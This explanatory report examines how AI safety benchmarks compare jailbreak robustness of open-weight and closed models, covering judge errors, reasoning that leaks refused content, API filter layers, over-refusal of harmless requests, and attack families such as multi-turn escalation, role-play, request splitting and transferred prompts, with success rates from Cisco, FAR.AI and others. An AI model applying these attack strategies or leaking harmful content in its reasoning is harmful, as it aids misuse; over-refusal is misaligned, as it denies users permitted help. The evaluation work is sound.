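**Response length.** Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judging errors explain why HarmBench's success rates fell as responses got longer, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. If so, a model that writes long answers could look safer than one that writes short ones. Setting the same length limit for every model helps, but a judge might still treat naturally long and short answers differently.

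**Blank and blocked replies.** Testers have handled blank replies, and requests that an API filter blocks, in at least three ways:

- A word list counts a blank reply as a success, because it contains no refusal. A trained classifier in one study made the same mistake with replies consisting only of an unknown-word or end-of-text marker, until the researchers removed them.
- Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, counted silence as safe but analysed it as a separate kind of failure.
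- Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) left out requests that the provider had blocked and reported them separately.

Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 requests, answers 10 harmfully and returns nothing for 20. The attack success rate is 30% if blank responses count as successes, 10% if they count as refusals and 12.5% if the tester excludes them. The tester should publish the number of blank responses so that readers can calculate all three rates.

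### Reasoning that reveals what the answer withholds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain the content that the final answer refuses to give. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3 8B works out detailed ways to get round drug testing and then refuses the request. Most tests would count this as safe. According to *HarmThoughts* (2026), existing safety evaluations largely focus on final responses, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels only the final answer as a refusal or compliance.

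Someone running an open-weight model can usually read its full reasoning, while a commercial service may show only a summary or nothing. A judge that reads all available text would therefore find more harmful content in the open-weight model's output, even if both models had reasoned in the same way. Judging only the final answers treats the models equally but misses reasoning that some users can see.

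A study that the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent illustrates both problems. It compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models. On standard tests based only on the final answer, two of the open-weight models scored within 1.4 points of Claude's 95 out of 100. The testers then used an AI agent that adapted its attacks and also read the models' reasoning. Claude's score dropped by 5 points, and the open-weight models' scores dropped by 36 to 44.

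In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro's final answer was a harmless status message, but its reasoning contained a planted password in full. In one case, Claude also leaked some harmful detail in its reasoning, so the problem wasn't confined to open-weight models.

The larger gap can't be attributed to visible reasoning alone, because the testers also changed the attacks. Each score was based on only 12 to 15 attempts in each of five areas. The study also doesn't state whether the reasoning returned by Claude's API was complete or a summary. If it was a summary, the testers had less text in which to find a leak.

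Testers can avoid much of the confusion by scoring the final answer and the reasoning separately. They should record hidden reasoning as untested, since they have no evidence that it is safe. How much a leak in the reasoning matters depends on how the model is used. A company that runs an open-weight model can hide the reasoning from its customers, although the company's logs may still contain it. Someone who has downloaded the model to misuse it can read the reasoning directly.

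Judging a model's reasoning is also harder than judging its answer, because the model might mention a dangerous method only to explain why it should refuse. *HarmThoughts* reports that automated judges became much less reliable when asked to identify specific kinds of harmful behaviour in reasoning.

### Why harmless requests are needed

A model can get a low attack success rate (ASR) by refusing everything, which is why JailbreakBench includes harmless requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) similarly pairs a safety score (1 − ASR) with a score for how helpfully the model answers harmless requests.

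Suppose one model answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 50% of harmless ones, while another answers 7% and refuses 4%. The first looks more than three times as safe if we compare only attack success rates. A bank choosing a customer chatbot would probably prefer the second, because the first would refuse half of customers' harmless questions.

The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in topic, as JailbreakBench's do. If the harmless requests are all about cooking, a model that refuses anything mentioning fraud will get a perfect score on them.

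The judge's ability to detect refusals needs a separate check. A word list, for example, might treat "I can't recommend this museum enough" as a refusal. *Blind, Not Weak* validated its judge on refusals as well as on harm.

If the tester disguises the harmful requests, the harmless ones need the same disguise. Suppose a model answers only 3% of harmful requests written in code. If it answers 90% of harmless requests in the same code, it can evidently read the code and is refusing the harmful requests. If it answers 5%, its low attack success rate probably means that it can't read the code.

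## Testing a bare model against a commercial service

A judge can correctly label a response as a refusal without identifying which part of the system refused. In a commercial service, the language model may have declined the request, or a separate filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. Comparisons often credit "the model" even when a filter blocked the request. Downloaded models usually run without such a filter.

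### The layers around a model

Suppose someone wants a forged vaccination certificate so that their dog can cross a border. A request to a commercial service may go through five layers:

1. An input filter, usually a small classifier, checks the request and may reject it before it reaches the model.
2. The service adds its own hidden instructions (the system prompt), which might tell the model not to help with forgery.
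3. The model answers or refuses, depending largely on how its developer trained it.
4. An output filter checks the answer and may withhold it or cut it off partway through.
5. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, and the company may suspend a customer who keeps asking for forged documents.

Not every service has all five. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's own measures.

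A person who downloads a model gets only the third layer. They write the system prompt themselves, so they can tell the model it works for a certificate forger. A company that offers the same model to customers can add filters around it, and its service might then be as well protected as a commercial developer's.

A typical jailbreak test sends each request separately and counts the harmful answers, so a commercial service's score reflects the first four layers together but mostly leaves out account monitoring. A misuser who loses their account after 20 requests has to open another one to continue, whereas a tester in the same position stops the test or asks the company for permission to go on. A commercial service may therefore be harder to misuse over time than its attack success rate (ASR) suggests.

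*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says it ranks safeguards, which it defines as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before it answers. But it describes the results as differences between models. FAR.AI estimated that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject area tested. It found no reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. A regulator worried about misuse needs these figures because they estimate the cost of defeating a whole service. But the low cost of attacking Grok could come from weak refusal training, weak filters or both.

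Gray Swan also reports its "safeguards" benchmarks for each model. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's overview labels both models as closed-weight but doesn't identify their filters.

Some older tables mark how each model was accessed. On its AILuminate leaderboard, MLCommons labels Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o "API" and Gemini 1.5 Pro "API, with option", and gives Gemma 2 9B no label. It also labels the open-weight Phi 3.5 MoE "API", so an open-weight model in a table isn't necessarily a bare one.

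Tests of a model alone may overstate how often jailbreaks would succeed against a deployed service, because the service may also filter inputs and outputs. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested jailbreaks on a full pipeline with both kinds of filter, and nearly every technique triggered at least one filter. However, a service might not use the filter that catches a given attack, and using every filter would block more harmless requests. Five filters that each wrongly block a different 2% of harmless requests would together block 10%.

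### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. It tests proprietary models through their developers' APIs and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each.

The index combines five tests. Four come from public evaluations, which Artificial Analysis runs as FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

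The original *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety, each with its own marking scheme of four to seven questions. Scale AI, which publishes a FORTRESS leaderboard, explains that every adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart and that a panel of language models judges the answers. OR-Bench concentrates on whether models refuse harmless requests, using many prompts that sound dangerous but aren't.

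Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideology, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This avoids most of the borderline requests on which developers' rules differ. Industry partners helped identify the harms of most concern. Some of these partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, release models themselves.

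The score is a mean of two rates that gives more weight to refusals. In its simplest form, such a mean is:

score = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless requests answered)

Here both rates are percentages, and w is more than one half. The weight can decide which model comes first. Suppose a commercial service with a strict filter refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while a downloaded model refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the downloaded model leads 92.5 to 84.5. If refusals get 80% of the weight, the commercial service leads 93.2 to 91.0. The order changes when refusals get about 74% of the weight. A commercial model's filters can therefore raise or lower its score.

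There are good reasons to test the open-weight Gemma without filters and the closed Gemini with them. An attacker would skip any filter added to Gemma, so including one would overstate its robustness, and an attacker can't reach Gemini without its filters.

But the results can't show which developer trained its model better, because a commercial model's filters may account for much of its robustness. The results may also understate the safety of an open-weight model that a hospital runs behind its own filters.

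Even as a measure of what an attacker can do, this comparison is incomplete. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, which a test of the unmodified model doesn't cover. Someone attacking a commercial model can try the web app or an authorised host, which may have different filters from the developer's API.

The index covered 56 models at launch, and the launch article also charts the open-weight models separately. Those models all ran locally without classifiers, so their chart is better evidence about training than the combined chart. Differences in size and settings could still account for some of the gaps between them.

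### Refusals by the API and by the model

Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. This is valuable information, but it doesn't reveal what a commercial model would have done without its filters. A made-up test of 100 harmful requests shows why:

| Outcome | Commercial service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocks the request | 60 | 0 |
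| Model refuses | 20 | 70 |
| Output filter withholds a harmful answer | 15 | 0 |
| User receives a harmful answer | 5 | 30 |

The attack success rate is 5% for the service and 30% for the downloaded model, so the service is harder to misuse. It is less clear which model is better at refusing. The commercial model refused only half of the 40 requests that reached it, while the downloaded model refused 70% of all 100. But those 40 had already got past a filter, so they were probably better disguised than the rest.

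The commercial model's refusal rate without an input filter depends on what it would have done with the 60 blocked requests. It would have refused somewhere between none and all of them, which gives these limits:

model's refusals ≤ refusals without the input filter ≤ model's refusals + requests blocked before the model

In the example, the range is 20% to 80%. If the tester can't tell an input block from an output block, as is often the case with a bare error code, the model might have refused all 75 blocked requests, and the upper limit rises to 95%. The downloaded model's 70% falls within both ranges, so either model could be the better trained.

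If the API had blocked only three requests, the range would be 3 points wide, and the comparison would be almost as informative as one without filters. Anyone using the index to compare training should therefore first check how many of a commercial model's refusals came from the API.

### Four possible comparisons

A tester could in principle test each kind of model with or without filters. The four pairings answer different questions.

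| Commercial model | Open-weight model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| With filters | Without filters | Which is easier for a determined attacker to misuse? |
| With filters | With filters | Which makes the safer service for ordinary customers? |
| Without filters | Without filters | Which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably? |
| Without filters | With filters | Can added filters make up for a difference in training? |

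When both models have filters, the result depends on which filter the tester adds to the open-weight model. A buyer should test the filter they plan to use. A researcher could try several, since a poor result with one filter might be weak evidence about the model.

When neither model has filters, the comparison also indicates what might happen if someone stole the commercial model's weights. Some customers might need to compare a bare commercial model with a filtered open-weight one. For example, a provider might agree to relax its filters for a security firm that needs help with realistic attacks on its clients' systems. The firm might compare that arrangement with running a downloaded model behind its own filters.

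Testing the open-weight model with and without a filter helps to explain a gap even when nobody can remove the commercial filters. In the made-up test above, the gap in ASR was 25 points. If a filter caught 22 of the downloaded model's 30 harmful answers, its ASR would fall to 8% and the gap to 3 points. This would show that an ordinary filter could account for most of the original gap, though it wouldn't prove that the models had equally good training.

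### Why outsiders can't remove the filters

The developer of a commercial model runs both the model and its filters on its own servers or an authorised host's. Some companies let customers relax certain filters, but customers can't check whether others are still active. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between a closed model's own behaviour and external filtering "empirically opaque". A tester can run an open-weight model without any filter and see whether it still refuses.

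Tests that aim to exclude filters have the same problem. Cisco says its May 2026 study of 15 closed models measured base-model behaviour and doesn't represent products with system prompts or content filters. Cisco could avoid adding filters of its own, but it couldn't confirm through API access alone that the providers weren't running any.

Outside testers who work with a developer get somewhat better access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic's external evaluators use an API with settings that prevent their prompts and results from being stored. These settings protect the test questions but don't necessarily remove any filters. The UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of a model, which may behave differently from the public version. Evaluators also gave Anthropic summaries of their findings so it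 could try to reproduce them on both the snapshots and the final versions.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proposal published by FAR.AI, argues that developers should report test results from before and after they add safeguards. The first tests measure what dangerous help a model could give, and the second measure whether it refuses under attack. A model that knows little chemistry may look safe even if its safeguards are poor. If its successor knows more chemistry, the same safeguards may not be enough.

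The proposal, written when o1 and Claude 3.5 were current, found that most companies reported half of this information or less. OpenAI gave both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic tested capabilities on "low-refusal" versions of its models, which it did not clearly define, and gave no results after safeguards. Google gave only results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba gave basic results after safeguards for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

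In a small demonstration, the researchers worked around their lack of access by estimating capability with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger filters. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and checked whether the models complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
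| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge but very different compliance rates, which suggests that their safeguards differed. The demonstration doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, because the compliance rate combines the effects of refusal training and any filters on the API.

The proposal has a similar gap. It uses "pre-mitigation" to mean before any safety intervention, including refusal training. Comparing results from that stage with results from the finished service would show the total effect of the safeguards, but not how much came from training and how much from filtering. For a fair comparison with downloaded models, developers would also have to publish results for the trained model with its filters off.

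Developers might object that attackers could use detailed capability scores to pick the models most worth breaking. The proposal partly addresses this, since its minimum standard requires developers to disclose only whether a model exceeds a set danger threshold. It also recommends giving government institutes secure access to models without safeguards, so that someone outside the company can verify its claims.

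### Reaching the same model by different routes

Testing one model through several routes can show how much the surrounding service matters. In *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, Çetin, Birinci and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini through both their APIs and their web apps in August 2024. They also ran the open-weight Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B locally. They sent each system 24 prompts asking for phishing material or a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types), and repeated each prompt ten times.

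The web apps complied more often than the APIs. This is surprising, since the researchers chose the apps because web services typically add extra moderation. They suggest that the apps may have had fewer restrictions or a different configuration. The apps' hidden instructions might also have made the models more likely to help, or the apps might have used different versions of the models, but an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

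Çetin and colleagues also found that the two local models often complied with all or nearly all of the malicious requests. This seems to be strong evidence that the commercial models were safer, though the size of the gap depends on whether GPT-4o and Gemini are judged by their app or API results. The local models also differed from the commercial ones in training and probably in size, so it is not certain that missing filters explain the gap.

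DeepSeek offers a more direct test, because people can use its models on the company's website or run the published weights. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) included DeepSeek V3 twice, once online and once as an open-source model. However, it lists the online version as released in December 2024 and the open-source one in March 2025. Any difference in their behavior could therefore come from the website's filters or from three months of further development.

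In the same study, Akiri and colleagues also accessed the commercial models in different ways, using an API for Claude Opus 4 but websites for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. If web apps comply more readily than APIs, as they did in the 2024 test, this could favour Claude.

Research on political censorship gives clearer evidence about which layer is responsible, although it isn't about jailbreaks. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about Taiwan's sovereignty through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. Some sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max returned an HTTP 400 error instead of an answer. The study interprets this as a sign that a filter on the server blocked the prompt before it reached the model. That is plausible, but the code only means "bad request" and doesn't identify whose software produced it.

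Some of DeepSeek R1's censorship must come from training rather than from filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites evidence that the censorship carries over to smaller models trained on R1's output, and those models can run without DeepSeek's API.

*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, using 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 responded to 12.9% of the prompts with formulaic praise of China that didn't answer the question, and refused another 0.5% outright. The praise probably came from V3's weights, since Microsoft would have little reason to add it.

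V3's censorship rate was much lower than R1's, but the choice of prompts makes R1 look worse. The researchers had collected prompts that R1 censored, so the list would leave out any that only V3 censored. The same bias arises when testers build a list of harmful requests from one model's failures and then use it to compare that model with others.

A better study of access routes would use one exact version of an open-weight model. The tester would send the same requests to a local copy and to the developer's service during the same week, with the same system prompt and as many of the same settings as possible. The difference in results would be a reasonable estimate of what the service adds. This isn't possible for a fully closed model, because there is no local copy.

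### Settings that testers can't match

Even without filters, a commercial model and a downloaded one rarely run under the same conditions. Reasoning mode can make an especially large difference. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Grok 4.1 Fast | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, single prompts | 34.15% | 23.98% |
| ASR, conversations of several turns | 88.30% | 43.47% |

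Chance is very unlikely to explain the 45-point fall in the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Cisco ran an average of about 97 conversations per model, with nearly five attacks in each. Even if all the attacks in each conversation succeeded or failed together, the margin of error on the fall would be about 12 points either way.

Grok had the worst multi-turn result in the study with reasoning off, but did much better than Gemini 3 Pro (73.35% ASR) with reasoning on. A buyer who read the result for one mode and used the other could be badly misled. Companies have a motive to turn reasoning off because it usually makes answers slower and more expensive.

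The extra reasoning may not have caused the improvement. Outsiders can't check whether xAI's servers also change the hidden instructions, filters or model version when a customer switches modes. The result also doesn't show that reasoning would help other models equally.

Turning reasoning on for every model isn't enough to make a comparison fair. One model might write a few sentences before answering and another several pages, and reasoning can't be turned off completely in some models. Running each model in all its available modes would be more informative but would cost more. Cisco recommends that providers document how reasoning modes, temperature, system-prompt settings and levels of protection affect safety.

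Temperature is similarly hard to match. A web app may not let users change it, and an API may restrict the range or ignore the setting for some models. The same temperature can also affect models differently. At a temperature of 1, each model chooses words according to its own unadjusted probabilities, so one might be almost certain to begin with a refusal while another is nearly as likely to begin with an answer as with a refusal. A tester can use each model's default to represent ordinary use, or try several temperatures to find out what an attacker could gain by changing the setting.

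System prompts vary even between tests with the same name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms and lists scores from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. The leaderboard runs used no system prompt, whereas the original study tested each model under two system-prompt conditions. Even when the tester adds no system prompt, the provider of a commercial model may have inserted its own.

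People who run open-weight models often compress them to save memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the parameters slightly changes the probabilities of the next word, which may be enough to turn a borderline refusal into an answer, or the reverse. Test results for the full weights may therefore not hold for the compressed copy that someone uses. Commercial providers can compress their models too, without telling anyone.

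A third-party host adds uncertainty because it chooses the compression and chat template and may add its own filters. In the JailbreakBench comparison described earlier, hosted and local copies differed by no more than 3 percentage points. That result is reassuring, but it covers only one host and a few older models, so it doesn't guarantee that every host runs a model faithfully. Routing services make this harder to check because they may send successive requests to different hosts.

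If a tester runs the commercial models in March and the open-weight ones in May, or spends weeks on one model, an unannounced API update could look like a difference in robustness. Alternating between models reduces this problem. The tester can also send the same requests at the start and end of the study. If the results differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the provider has probably changed something.

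Some companies offer dated versions, such as the "20241022" that MLCommons records for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A dated name should mean that the weights stay the same, but the company can still change the filters around them, so researchers still need to record the test date along with the version name.

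## How the choice of attacks affects the ranking

Two testers who use the same requests, settings and judge can still rank models differently if they choose different attacks. Most attacks belong to one of five families, and each family tends to make some models look safer than they are.

| Family | What the tester does | Models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Sends every model the same prepared text | Models whose developers have already seen the text |
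| Search with internal access | Uses the target's weights to find text that makes it comply | Closed models, because outsiders can't run the search on them |
| Transfer | Develops text on one model and sends it to another | Closed models, and any target unlike the model used for the search |
| Adaptive attack | Revises the attack after reading the target's replies | Models that are expensive to query |
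| Multi-turn conversation | Works towards the harmful request over several messages | Weak models that lose track of the conversation |

The attack families overlap. A multi-turn attack is usually also adaptive, and a fixed list may contain text that someone found using another model's weights.

### Fixed prompts

A fixed list of attack prompts is inexpensive to run, and every model gets exactly the same text. But if the list is published, developers can train a model to refuse those prompts, or set a filter to catch them, without making the model any better at resisting reworded versions. *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI adapted public jailbreaks for its tests instead of copying them because providers patch prompts that circulate widely.

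A list of attacks tends to favour commercial models as it ages, because their developers can patch them while downloaded copies of open-weight models stay the same. Part of this advantage is real, because someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum will fail against the patched model. But resistance to old attacks doesn't show how the model would handle a new one.

Developers don't always add filters to their own APIs. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter. A jailbreak written for the previous model and shared on social media still had a 100% success rate.

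Fixed prompts can also miss serious weaknesses. On attack prompts from JailbreakBench, Ubicloud gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 points out of 100, against 100 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Yet the three attacks that Struppek and colleagues tried succeeded against DeepSeek on 98 to 100% of requests in every subject area. The two tests used different requests, so the attacks may not explain the whole contrast. But DeepSeek refused all of Struppek's requests when the researchers stated them plainly, so it wouldn't have answered them without the attacks.

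### Searches that use the weights, and transferred attacks

A tester who has a model's weights can run a program that estimates how small changes to a prompt affect the model's chance of complying, then keeps the changes that raise it. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they can use this method against it only by transfer, which means trying prompts developed on open-weight models.

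Suppose a direct search would succeed on 60 of 100 requests against either an open-weight model or a closed one. The tester runs the search only on the open-weight model, reports a 60% success rate, and then tries the successful prompts on the closed model. If only 40% of them still work, the closed model's reported rate is 24%. It looks more than twice as safe even though a direct search would succeed equally often against both.

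A transferred score is therefore best read as a lower limit on the closed model's weakness, and the true figure may be far higher. PromptBench's result for GPT-4, described earlier, probably understates that model's weakness for the same reason.

Testers can make the comparison more even by developing the attack on a third model and transferring it to both targets. This will probably understate both models' weaknesses, and it still favours the target that has less in common with the third model. The right approach depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator should want to see the results of searching for attacks directly on the open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same. A researcher comparing refusal training would learn more from attacking both models in the same way.

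### Adaptive attacks

Many adaptive attacks need only the target's replies, so a tester can run them on both open and closed models. They can also be much stronger than fixed prompts. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences. Fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A ranking based on the fixed attacks would have been of very little use in choosing which defence to buy.

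In practice, adaptive attacks may still favour closed models, because they can take thousands of queries, which the provider charges for and may notice.

### Cisco's two studies of single prompts and conversations

Chang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models in a study Cisco published in November 2025. For the single-turn test, they sent each model the same 1,024 prompts, drawn at random from a private database.

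For the multi-turn test, they defined 96 harmful goals and five strategies:

- escalating gradually;
- splitting the request into harmless-looking parts;
- role-play;
- being vague about the purpose;
- reframing the request after a refusal.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, wrote the attacker's messages, adapted them to the target's replies and judged the result. Conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns.

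| Open-weight model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | +70.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | +70.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | +73.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | +61.58 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | +47.85 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | +40.94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | +33.32 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | +10.53 |
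| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | +51.10 |

Attacks succeeded more often in conversation than on single prompts against all eight models. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, although their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. VentureBeat reported that success rates rose from 13% to 92%, but the first figure is the average of all eight models on single prompts and the second is the worst model's result in conversation. The average in conversation was 64%.

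Gemma 3 1B ranked fifth for safety on single prompts but first in conversation. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on alignment may explain this. However, Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, so it may have lost track of the conversation or failed to write anything harmful enough to count. Testing a larger Gemma the same way would help show which explanation is right.

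Cisco tested closed models in May 2026. It sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all. The 15 include Grok 4.1 Fast twice, with reasoning off and on. These nine had the following results:

| Closed model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
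| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The rates for the other four Claude models rose from at most 3.64% on single prompts to between 12.97% and 16.20% in multi-turn conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%.

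GPT-5.4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite switch order depending on whether the attack is a single prompt or a conversation. Single-turn attacks succeeded about 12 times as often against Nova 2 Lite as against GPT-5.4. In multi-turn attacks, Nova 2 Lite was the safest of all 15 models, and attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded three times as often. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, each with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order among those six means little.

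Averaging the two tests can hide these differences. The public leaderboard that Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced for Cisco gives equal weight to a model's resistance to attacks in single prompts and in conversations. That formula gives Nova Lite 53.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro 54.3 on the figures above, although Nova Lite fails on most single prompts and Gemini on most conversations. On these tests, Gemini is the safer choice for a search box that takes one question at a time, and Nova Lite is safer for a tutor that holds long conversations.

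The difference in results between the two tests isn't purely an effect of conversation, because the requests differed too. The single prompts covered hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, among other things, while the conversations covered topics such as murder, bomb threats and extracting hidden prompts. Nova Lite may have done badly on single prompts because of the particular prompts Cisco chose. Sending the same requests in both forms would better separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the requests.

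That experiment would also have to account for the number of tries, since a seven-turn conversation gives the attacker up to seven chances. If each single prompt in the open-weight study were sent seven times, with the same chance of success each time, the average share that succeeded at least once could rise from 13% to as much as 63%, almost the 64% that Cisco found in conversation. The share would be lower if some prompts never succeed, as is likely, but repeated tries alone might still account for much of the increase.

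### Subtracting one study from the other

The open-weight models averaged 64.2% under multi-turn attack, and the unweighted mean of the 15 closed models' published rates is 27.5%. The gap depends heavily on how it is calculated, so this 37-point difference is not enough to conclude that open-weight models are that much less safe in conversation.

| Comparison | Open-weight | Closed | Open minus closed, in points |
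|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn, mean of models | 64.2% | 27.5% | +36.7 |
| Multi-turn, median model | 66.9% | 16.2% | +50.7 |
| Multi-turn, each developer counted once | 64.2% | 38.7% | +25.5 |
| Single-turn, mean of models | 13.1% | At least 17.4% | −4.3 or lower |

Counting each developer once narrows the gap between the means from 36.7 to 25.5 points, because nine of the 15 closed entries were Anthropic and OpenAI models, which averaged only 16%. On single prompts, the closed models look worse than the open-weight ones. The three Amazon models contribute nearly 11 points to the closed average.

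The choice of strategy also affects the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. Role-play was the least successful of the five strategies against the open-weight models, with an average success rate of 61.7%, but the most successful against the closed ones, at 29.9%. A tester who used only role-play would find a gap of 32 points, while one who used only gradual escalation would find a gap of 44.

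The studies also differed in ways that no choice of average can correct.

| | Open-weight study | Closed study |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| Single prompts per model | 1,024, drawn at random | 2,006, chosen partly because they had worked before |
| Multi-turn test | 499 conversations | 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations |
| Unit scored | Conversation | Attack |
| Model size | From 1 billion parameters upwards | Mostly undisclosed |
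| Labelling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Existing labels, which the study didn't recheck |

The closed models had received up to six more months of safety work, which could widen the gap in conversational attacks. Choosing prompts that had worked before probably raised the single-turn attack success rates against the closed models, which may be why the gap reverses between single-turn and conversational attacks.

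The unit could matter most. In the closed study, a conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. If each of five attacks had an independent 27.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 80% of conversations. The two units may be more alike than they sound, since trying 96 goals with five strategies takes 480 conversations if each uses one strategy. But the paper puts the total at 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model. A rate of 64% would then have a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 4 points if each model had 499 conversations.

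Some conclusions still hold. In both studies, the order of the models depended on whether the tester used single prompts or conversations. The open-weight and closed groups also overlap. Gemma 3 1B had a lower multi-turn rate than five of the closed entries, and Grok with reasoning off had a higher rate than every open-weight model except Mistral Large 2. Still, seven of the eight open-weight models had rates above 39%, compared with three of the 15 closed entries. As a group, the open-weight models in the earlier test were probably weaker in conversation, but the studies can't show by how much.

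Cisco interprets multi-turn vulnerability as "a structural property of the current frontier", whether or not a developer publishes the weights. Most of the results fit this interpretation, but Amazon's do not, since its robustness improved in multi-turn conversations.

Rankings that test closed and open-weight models with the same procedure are a better basis for comparison, and they also show overlap between the two groups. According to *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, the bottom ten of Cisco's leaderboard included models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights, and from xAI, whose Grok models in these tests are closed. On a security index that F5 Labs (2026) published in July, the closed Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 46.58 and the closed Grok 4.3 scored 16.25. Using the same procedure still can't remove every difference, because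 some providers' filters can't be turned off, as Sambamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge.

### The cost of breaking a model

Instead of reporting an attack success rate, FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works reliably:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

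The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They ran these on four closed models, using 360 requests divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

The researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per domain and required it to succeed on at least half. They tested the attacks that passed on 24 new requests per domain with the same pass mark, then on the full 72. They called an attack universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

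| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by the expert | Estimated cost using random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
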